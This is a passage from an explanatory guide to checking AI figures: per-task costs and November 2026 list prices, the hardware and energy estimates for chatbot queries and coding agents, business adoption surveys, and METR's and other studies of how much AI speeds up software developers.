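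Denain agrees that these costs can be significant at first but doubts that they last. In April 2025, o4-mini at high reasoning effort needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with about 5 million. The cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Since the number of tokens fell almost ninefold, the newer model must have cost nearly three times as much per token. A reader who looked only at list prices would have concluded that this work had become more expensive.

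Denain roughly estimates that the cost of doing a given job with AI generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Denain adds that the fall could slow down, because very small models may never become good general agents. The measured fall could also be larger than the real one, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Denain considers Epoch AI's earlier price estimates poor evidence on this question because they exclude reasoning models.

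Denain objects that OpenAI's reinforcement learning chart has few data points and no numbers on the axis for computing power. Another study found that a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope, though on a much smaller scale. The factor of 10,000 is therefore a weak basis for forecasting future progress.

Ord and Denain are mostly describing different quantities. Denain describes the price of a fixed capability, while Ord is concerned with the cost of using the newest capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues found support for both views. The cost of a given score fell, but the cost of running the best available model on their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Holding the cost of the run constant removed about half the apparent progress among best-value models on GPQA Diamond. The average cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, and running SWE-bench Verified cost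 thousands of dollars for some models.

Someone who needs the same job done every year can therefore expect it to get cheaper, as Denain argues, but someone who always moves to the best model may face rising bills, as Ord argues. The evidence for a steep increase in frontier costs comes from only a handful of record-setting models per benchmark, though, and costs don't rise with every release. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI's newest flagship beat the previous one, GPT-6 Astra, by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The figure comes from OpenAI, which also chose which tests to highlight.

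### List prices in November 2026

The prices below are in dollars per million tokens. They come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, as of 21 November 2026, and Anthropic's *Pricing*, as of 13 November. Cached input is text that the provider has recently processed for the same customer and can reuse.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
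| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.00 | 1.50 | 75.00 |

Anthropic and OpenAI both cut the price of their flagship model by 20% in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the price of the previous version, Fable 5.1, as $10 and $50, the same as OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Astra.

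GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the same input and output prices, but their costs per task can be very different. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost, and that Astra cost about a sixth as much on a test of legal work. Cached input is cheaper on Fable, so the gap is probably mostly due to how many tokens each model used. The Agents' Last Exam comparison is not quite like for like, because Fable's results leave out nine tasks where a fallback model was used.

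A cheaper model can soon match an earlier flagship. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI says it scores higher than Astra on an evaluation called LifeVal at about a seventh of the cost. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* reports that earlier in 2026 an independent evaluator, Artificial Analysis, put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol one point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its Intelligence Index, at a third of the cost.

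Prices also rise. Claude 3 Haiku cost $0.50 per million tokens in Epoch AI's data, while its successor, Claude 3.5 Haiku, cost $1.60. OpenAI has announced that Ultrafast, a faster way of running its newest models, will go from three times the standard rate to six times on 1 March 2027. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra will then cost $240 instead of $120. Prices can also rise when discounts end. In September, OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 and $20 and said that this promotional pricing would last at least until 21 November. By November, it had moved that date to the 30th. Even open-weight models can become more expensive as they age, because the cheapest hosts stop offering them. Gundlach and colleagues found such increases and excluded them from their estimates.

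A higher list price doesn't always mean a higher bill. GPT-6 Astra launched at two and a half times the September price of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI estimated that Astra cost less per task than earlier models because it used fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis, which Willison quotes, found that Astra and Sol cost about the same on its coding index at maximum effort.

The reverse also happens. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) asked both versions of Astra, at several levels of reasoning effort, to draw a pelican riding a bicycle.

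| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18.37¢ | 11.55¢ | −37% |
| Extra high | 33.85¢ | 17.70¢ | −48% |
| Maximum | 63.21¢ | 88.71¢ | +40% |

At maximum effort, the drawing cost 40% more although each token cost 20% less, so the new model must have used about 75% more tokens. Each figure comes from a single drawing, and another attempt could give a different result. Still, the example shows why a claim that a new model is cheaper should include the effort setting.

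A bill can rise even when the text and the price per token stay the same, because models split text into tokens in different ways. Anthropic says the method it introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text, so a document could cost up to 35% more to process.

### Checking a quoted cost

Suppose an article from September 2025 says that analysing a long document with Claude Opus 4.1 costs $1.88. The first things to establish are the exact model, the date and the number of tokens. If the job used 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, the price list gives

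50,000 × $15/1,000,000 + 15,000 × $75/1,000,000 = $1.875,

so the claim is correct for that model. If the sum didn't match, the quoted cost might include a discount or extra charges, or it might leave out the reasoning tokens. An estimate based only on the length of the visible answer can be far too low. Web searches are a common extra charge, at $10 per 1,000 with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The next step is to find today's cost for the same job. The table uses Claude Opus 5.5, and each row includes the adjustments from the rows above it.

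| Adjustment | Cost of the job |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, as quoted | $1.88 |
| Same token counts on Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.50 |
| 35% more tokens for the same text | $0.68 |
| 80% of the input comes from the cache | $0.47 |
| Half-price batch processing | $0.23 |
| One attempt in five fails | $0.29 |

Whether the discounts apply depends on the job. Caching helps when many requests share the same text, such as when an agent resends its growing conversation at every step or someone asks several questions about one document. With Anthropic, storing the text costs 25% more than ordinary input for five minutes, or twice as much for an hour, so caching text that nobody uses again raises the bill. The batch discount is for work that can wait, which usually rules out live conversations. Prompt length can also affect the price. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much once a prompt exceeds 100,000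 tokens, and the higher rate covers the whole request.

For retries, the calculation is

cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed.

This assumes that someone notices each failure and that another attempt has the same chance of success. METR found that GPT-5 always failed on some tasks, so the second assumption can be badly wrong. Retrying such tasks adds to the cost without producing a result.

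The cheapest current equivalent may come from another product line or another developer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol both cost half as much per token as Opus 5.5. Benchmarks can help narrow down which models to try, but only a test on similar documents can show whether one is good enough.

That test should also count the time people spend checking the output. Suppose Sonnet succeeds on half its attempts and uses as many tokens as Opus. It then costs $0.23 per completed job, compared with $0.29 for Opus. But if a reviewer earning $60 an hour needs ten minutes to check each attempt, checking adds $20.00 per completed job with Sonnet and $12.50 with Opus, which makes Opus much cheaper overall despite its higher token price.

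## Reading reports on computing infrastructure and energy use

Part of what users pay for a model covers the chips, buildings and electricity needed to run it. Reports on this infrastructure go out of date at different speeds. Satellite images can show a data centre years before it opens, but the energy used to produce one chatbot answer can fall tenfold in a year without any visible change to the site.

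### How researchers produce the figures

Nobody publishes a count of the world's AI chips, so researchers infer it from sales. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, uses Epoch AI's data to put the total at about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022. The estimate comes from company revenue, financial disclosures and analysts' reports.

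The last point on the chart is probably too low. The world's total grew by 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025 but by only 0.5 million in the fourth. Sales are unlikely to have fallen that sharply, so the data for the fourth quarter were probably incomplete.

The chips sold by the end of 2025 had a combined power rating of 11.8 gigawatts (GW). If cooling, networking and other equipment are assumed to bring the total to about 2.5 times that, it comes to 29.6 GW, close to New York state's peak demand. This is what the equipment could draw if all of it were installed and running at full power. Actual use was lower. According to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*, data centres consumed about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, a third of it in centres focused on AI, so those centres drew about 18 GW on average.

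Researchers study individual sites using satellite images, permits and company announcements. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power the site can handle. The International Energy Agency (IEA) also tracks AI data centres by satellite. In April 2026, it reported in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the capacity of the most advanced sites had more than tripled in 18 months.

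Contracts and planning applications reach further into the future but are less reliable. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf (2026) counted 47 GW of planned gas power at data centre sites in the United States. The IEA found that developers had started clearing land or building for only about a fifth of such projects, and it expected 15 to 27 GW to be powering data centres worldwide by 2030. Developers also tend to request larger grid connections than their data centres need at first, so a signed contract doesn't show how much power a site will use.

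### A live dashboard and an annual report

Epoch AI updated its dashboard of AI trends on 5 November 2026, so the page was one month old on 5 December. Stanford published the AI Index on 13 April (Lynch, 2026, *Inside the AI Index*), but much of its data was already old by then.

| Figure in the AI Index | Date of the data | Age at publication | Age on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of all AI chips, 17.1 million H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | 3 months | 11 months |
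| Power demand of AI systems, 9.4 GW | End of 2024 | 15 months | 23 months |
| Energy of a short GPT-4o query, 0.42 watt-hours | March 2025 | 12 months | 20 months |
| Energy of a Google search, 0.3 watt-hours | January 2009 | 17 years | Almost 18 years |

The 9.4 GW and 29.6 GW figures appear in the same chapter but are for dates a year apart. Most of the gap is growth during that year, because the method behind the higher figure gives 13.5 GW for the end of 2024. A reader who takes the lower figure as current will be too low by a factor of three.

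A dashboard's date can also be misleading, because it shows when somebody last changed the page, and some of the rates may rest on data from months earlier. The annual report has other advantages, including long data series and notes on what the figures leave out. According to one note, the chip data start in 2022 for Nvidia and Google but only in 2024 for other companies, which makes early growth look slightly faster than it was.

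### What the main rates mean

Epoch AI's dashboard summarises the growth of AI infrastructure in a few numbers.

| Quantity | Rate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train a frontier language model | 5-fold a year | Since 2020 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold a year | Since 2024 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, after inflation | 1.49-fold a year | Since 2023 |
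| Time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre | 2.1 years | – |

Training compute, the total number of calculations in a training run, has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. It can grow faster than chip sales because developers use more chips at once and train for longer. But if both keep growing at their current rates, a single frontier run's share of newly sold computing power will roughly double each year, which can't go on indefinitely.

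Dividing growth in computing power sold by growth in performance per dollar gives growth in spending, about 1.7-fold a year. This is close to the 75% rise in capital spending that the IEA expected from the largest technology companies in 2026, although their spending also covers buildings and other equipment.

These rates can change quickly. The computing power of chips sold grew about 6-fold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. A forecaster who extended the 2023 rate for two more years would have predicted 36-fold growth, when the actual growth was about 6-fold.

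Growth rates also differ depending on whether they describe new sales or all the chips in existence. Stanford HAI gives a rate of 3.3-fold a year for the total stock. In its chart, the stock grew by that factor between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, while the amount added per quarter grew 2.9-fold. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the stock of Nvidia chips alone doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3-fold a year. All of these can be correct, but a writer who compares a stock figure from one year with a sales figure from the next will find a slowdown that may not exist.

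Performance per dollar has improved unevenly. A buyer got almost no more computing per dollar in mid-2024 than at the start of 2023, but performance per dollar then roughly doubled as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips came to account for most spending. Anyone using the 49% average to plan a purchase next year would therefore also need to know which chips will be on sale.

Memory has been in short supply in 2026. AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In April the IEA described a shortage that had developed over the previous six months, and expected it to last until at least the end of 2027. Kauf lists memory among the bottlenecks that delay new data centres, alongside gas turbines, transformers and grid connections. Such a shortage raises memory prices, which can make a whole system more expensive even while its chips give more computing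 per dollar.

Stanford HAI reports that the cost of computing on graphics chips fell by more than 99% between 2006 and 2024. Those figures end before the shortage and cannot be used to estimate what a whole computer costs now.

### What construction can and cannot reveal

Since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, most of those due to open by the end of 2028 should already be under construction. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Readers get less warning of smaller sites. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* cites a 140-megawatt data centre that xAI brought online in 122 days.

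This long lead time helps some infrastructure forecasts stay current. In April 2025 the IEA projected that data centres would use 945 TWh in 2030, and a year later its central figure was 950 TWh. Investment had surged in the meantime, but shortages of equipment and grid connections limited how fast companies could build.

Software improvements leave no such trace. Google reports that the energy its Gemini assistant uses for a typical text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Better chips can explain only a small part of that, so someone counting buildings or chips would have missed most of the change.

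An outsider also can't tell from a building whether its chips are training a model, answering users or running experiments. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. Ostrovsky shows that the final training run took less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The cost of a model's final training run is therefore a poor guide to the cost of developing the model. Satellite images can't show how capable an unreleased model is or how many of the installed chips are in use.

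Developers could fill these gaps, but they have been disclosing less. Stanford HAI found that transparency about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, declined in 2025 after improving the year before. Many of the newest models are missing from its chart of power used in training because their developers disclose too little. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) found a longer decline in environmental reporting across 754 notable models. The share whose developers directly reported energy use or emissions peaked at 10% in 2022. By early 2025, most developers released too little information for outsiders to estimate either one.

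Researchers fill in the missing data with their own models, so many published numbers rest on a few sets of assumptions. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 estimates of the energy that AI tasks use. Of these, 98 came from modelling and only 22 from direct measurement. One modelling study supplied 91 of the 134.

### The energy used by a chatbot query

For years the standard figure for ChatGPT's energy use was 3 watt-hours (Wh) per query, ten times as much as a Google search. An article by Alex de Vries in the journal *Joule* in October 2023 made it widely known. Luccioni and colleagues trace it to a remark by John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, that an exchange with a language model "likely cost 10 times more than a standard keyword search". Multiplying Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search by ten gives 3 Wh. But Hennessy was talking about cost rather than energy,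 and he had no inside knowledge of OpenAI's systems.

Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* traces the figure to a different source, a February 2023 calculation by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Bahi lists two estimates from de Vries's article, so both accounts are probably right. SemiAnalysis assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, far more than a typical exchange uses.

In early 2025, Epoch AI repeated the exercise for GPT-4o. Generating a token takes about two calculations for each parameter the model uses, and Epoch AI assumed 100 billion such parameters and an answer of 500 tokens:

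500 × 2 × 100 billion = 100 trillion calculations.

An H100 can do 989 trillion calculations a second, but Epoch AI assumed that it achieves only 10% of this when serving users. The answer then takes about one second of one chip's time. With its share of the server and the building, the chip can draw 1,500 watts, and Epoch AI assumed 70% of that:

1 second × 1,500 watts × 0.7 = 1,050 watt-seconds ≈ 0.3 Wh.

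Most of the tenfold drop comes from changed assumptions about the query and the model. If energy rises in proportion to answer length and model size, cutting the answer from 2,000 tokens to 500 and the model from 175 billion parameters to 100 billion explains a factor of seven. Newer chips and a lower assumed power draw account for much of the rest. Global Footprint Network (2026) points out that one number is an estimate of how much power ChatGPT's infrastructure might have needed in 2023, while the other is an estimate of how much energy a representative query uses on modern equipment.

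Epoch AI said its estimate was also uncertain, and that other assumptions could give anything from 0.1 to 4 Wh, a range that includes the old figure. Two companies then published numbers close to 0.3 Wh. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh, but didn't explain what that covered. In August, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Google described their full method in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* and found that the median text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 Wh. This includes the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and cooling and other overheads. It leaves out training, outside networks and the user's own device. Counting only active AI chips gave 0.10 Wh for the same prompts.

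Given Google's 33-fold improvement, if the median Gemini prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, it used about 8 Wh a year earlier. This casts doubt on the common claim that 3 Wh was always far too high an estimate for a ChatGPT query. Gemini's efficiency in 2024 can't settle what a ChatGPT query used in 2023, but the 3 Wh estimate, even if poorly founded, may have been roughly right for some services at the time.

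The figures published in 2026 for simple text have stayed in the same range. Ostrovsky gives 0.6 Wh for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, which is higher partly because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference* reports that a 2026 study in *Joule* by Oviedo and colleagues estimated 0.31 Wh for a typical 300-token answer and 3.91 Wh when longer reasoning raised the output to 5,000 tokens. Bahi's October 2026 database gives reference values for several tasks.

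| Task | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Estimates used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 7 |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 3 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 10, nine of them from one study |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 | 3 |
| Task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 |

The median in the first row, 0.34 Wh, is itself one of the seven estimates, the one Altman gave in June 2025. The other estimates make it credible, since five figures for standard chatbots lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Still, someone who cites it as an October 2026 measurement would be citing a 16-month-old statement with no published method.

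### How the old figure kept circulating

Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use published by 11 April 2025. Journalists repeated the 3 Wh figure or the comparison with ten Google searches in 53 of them, and urged caution about such numbers in only five. The count of 53 shows how far a weak estimate had spread, but many of the articles may have appeared before Epoch AI's revision, so it doesn't show how many journalists ignored a better estimate.

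The comparison with a Google search has lasted even longer. In April 2026, Stanford HAI wrote that a short GPT-4o query used 40% more energy than a search. The search figure was 17 years old and predated Google's use of language models in search, and OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT two months earlier. Bahi also quotes the search figure but gives its year, so the reader can judge whether it still applies.

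New figures can also be wrong. Fast Company Middle East reported that the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's median prompt to a coding agent used around 150 kilowatt-hours. The correct unit is watt-hours, which are a thousand times smaller, and the figure is an average, not a median. Comparing the figure with household use would have revealed the unit error, because 150 kilowatt-hours would power an average American home for about five days.

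### Why agents need a different unit

Hausfather gives his own account in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (Skeptical Science, August 2026). Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. These prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, about 12 per prompt, and the model processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 0.4% of the tokens were text the model wrote, and about 96% were cache reads, in which the agent rereads its earlier work at each step.

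The software's logs contain exact token counts, but Anthropic doesn't publish the energy per token. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) estimated it by scaling from published figures for ordinary queries. The table applies Couch's values, as Bahi lists them, to Hausfather's token counts.

| Type of token | Millions of tokens | Wh per million | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 3,072 | 39 | 120 |
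| New input | 115 | 390 | 45 |
| Output | 13 | 1,950 | 25 |
| Total | 3,200 | – | 190 |

This is close to Hausfather's central estimate of 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt. The largest row is also the least certain. Couch assumes that reading a token from the cache takes 10% as much energy as processing a new one. If the figure were 1%, the total would be about 82 kWh, and at 25% it would be about 370 kWh.

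Energy use can vary even more between users. Couch's median session used about 41 Wh, while Hausfather's used about 600 Wh because Hausfather ran long data analyses with several agents at once. A claim about "the energy of an agent prompt" therefore means little without the number of tokens or a description of the job. Hausfather compares counting prompts to measuring driving by the number of trips.

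Electricity demand depends far more on how many tasks people give to agents than on the exact energy of a chat answer. At 0.34 Wh each, a billion chat messages a day need an average of only 14 MW. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each gave an agent ten tasks a day, at 150 Wh per task, the agents would need about 63 GW, nearly as much as all the world's data centres were expected to draw on average in 2026. This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, and it applies one heavy user's average to a billion people. Only the companies that run the agents could provide better data, and none has yet published a measurement.

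## Checking figures on who uses AI and what it does for their work

The energy that agents use depends on how much work people give them. Figures on how much people use AI go out of date differently from test scores, which each describe one model on one test. A figure such as "18% of US firms use AI" goes out of date as the group of users and their tools change, and the survey question behind it may change too.

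The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. On 17 November 2025, it replaced a question about using AI in "producing goods or services" with one about using it in "any of its business functions". A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write job adverts could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in December. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms were using AI by the end of June 2025, roughly the share that had planned at the start of the year to use it within six months. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share at about 18% at the end of the year. Some of that apparent doubling may come from the change in the question.

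Some of the increase was real, since the share had grown by 68% in the year to September under the old question. The two figures alone can't show how much of the later jump came from the new wording. Poleg's chart of the survey leaves a break where the question changed, which is the safest way to present such a series.

### Surveys, payment records and usage logs

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed reports a later figure from the same survey, just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026, which appears in a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. The Census Bureau has since published newer results, and Poleg's chart runs to 23 August.

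Payment records give a much higher figure. Ramp, which provides company cards and pays bills for businesses, counts a customer as an AI user in any month the customer pays for an AI product. By that definition, 55.9% of its US customers used AI in September 2026.

AI developers' own usage logs are a third kind of evidence. For the Anthropic Economic Index, Claude classifies anonymised samples of conversations and API requests. Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026) describes the categories, which include how complex the task was, whether it was for work, and how successful Claude was.

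| Source | Who is in the data | What counts as use | Frequency | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | Sample of all US employers outside farming | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Every two weeks | Just over 21%, second quarter of 2026 |
| Ramp | More than 85,000 US firms that use Ramp | Any payment for AI during the month | Monthly | 55.9%, September 2026 |
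| Stanford HAI | Organisations that answered a survey | Use reported by the organisation | Yearly | 88%, 2025 |
| Anthropic | People and programs using Claude | A conversation or API request | Every few months | No adoption rate; latest edition June 2026 |

The first three rows differ mostly because they measure different things. The Census figure gives a café with five staff the same weight as a bank with 50,000, and most firms are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that those firms employed 32% of workers. The 32% includes everyone at those firms, whether or not they used AI themselves. In another survey, in November 2025, about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. That figure may be higher partly because employees can use a chatbot without their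 employer knowing or mentioning it.

Firms that choose Ramp may be keener on new software than other firms. Industry mix can't explain the gap, because even in accommodation and food, the lowest of the sectors Ramp lists, 33% of customers paid for AI. Ramp's definition is also broad, since it counts any firm that pays for a single subscription for one employee. The median paying firm spent only $15.70 per employee per month, while the median among the top 1% spent $9,567.53. But Ramp misses free tools and personal accounts, so its figure could be too low for its own customers and still too high for American businesses as a whole.

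Anthropic's index can't be used to calculate an adoption rate, because it covers only people and companies that already use Claude. It is more useful for learning what they use Claude for. Those uses can change with each model, and the January 2026 report used conversations from November 2025, just before Claude Opus 4.5 came out. The next report, Anthropic's *Learning curves* (March 2026), sampled one week in February, when Opus 4.6 was released. In June, Anthropic (2026) changed its sampling and added a classifier, so differences between the March and June reports may come from the change in method. The success ratings need extra caution because Claude grades its own conversations.

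Frequently updated figures make it easy to mistake a pause for a trend. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) reported in December that adoption had stayed at 45% in November. The headline was accurate for that month, but ten months later the figure was 11 points higher. Suppliers' positions can change just as fast. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI among Ramp's customers in April, by 34.4% to 32.3%. By September both had grown, to 43.8% and 40.6%. An article from March that used the same data to call OpenAI the leading supplier was out of date within weeks.

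### METR's trial with experienced programmers

Adoption figures don't show whether AI helps the people who use it. The best-known experiment on that question comes from METR, the organisation behind the time horizons discussed earlier. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

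Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for that task. Developers described the work before the coin flip, so using AI to split one job into several or pad the code could not make them look more productive. Where AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, with AI allowed on 136 of them.

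The measure was

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Becker and colleagues used the developers' forecasts to correct for this. The table applies the estimates to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

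| Estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers were good at judging which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI affected that time, and months of using it hardly changed their minds. Screen recordings suggest that with AI allowed, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but also had to spend time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

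Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the size and complexity of the code. They added that AI might well speed up people working on small or unfamiliar projects, and that later models might help even in this setting. Many people who quote the 19% figure leave out both caveats.

### Why the follow-up was hard to interpret

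METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published results from more than 800 tasks in February 2026. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers both results unreliable.

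The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each, with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 36 hours to 18. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task from an experiment measuring time saved, the result will be zero.

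METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the inconvenience. Some left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit. This is convincing for the time saved, since withheld tasks, missing enthusiasts and unfinished work all lower the estimates. It is less clear for the value of the work, because some developers said its quality differed between the two conditions. In its progress report for February 2026, METR takes the data as a sign that newer models materially speed developers up, but the size of the effect remains unknown.

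The 19% slowdown is still a sound measurement for those developers using early-2025 tools, but by December 2026 it shouldn't be used to describe what AI does for programmers. The gap between the effect developers believed AI had on their speed and the measured effect has held up better. It is a finding about people's judgment, and METR's second experiment didn't overturn it.

That gap matters because researchers often use surveys when experiments become impractical. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI. Developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (119 ÷ 80). If the survey participants overestimated theirs by the same factor, they were actually working twice as fast. The error may differ for other people and newer tools, but METR also has doubts about the answers. Its staff,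 who knew about the earlier result, reported smaller gains than any other group.

### More code, but not as much more software

Researchers who use company records don't have to persuade people to work without AI, but they have a harder time separating cause from effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main code.

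In April 2026, the average active developer at the company submitted 44.3 pull requests, about double the 21.2 a month in early 2025. One analysis compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used developers who weren't using it to account for changes that affected everyone. It estimated that using AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among both users and non-users, and AI may have caused some, all or none of it, so AI's total effect could be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.09 times. Even the lower figure is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

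The increase doesn't seem to come from splitting work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so there were twice as many pull requests per reviewer. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the code could still be slowly becoming harder to maintain.

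Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed developers' work further, up to the release of software. They used data from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

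| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The usual summary is that coding activity rose by 180% and releases by 30%, but the two figures don't cover quite the same tools. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, explains that Demirer and colleagues did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, so it is fairer to compare 140% with 30%, which is still a large gap.

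Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the people who test, review and release it. For a single stage where code and human effort start at 1 and have equal weight, this gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

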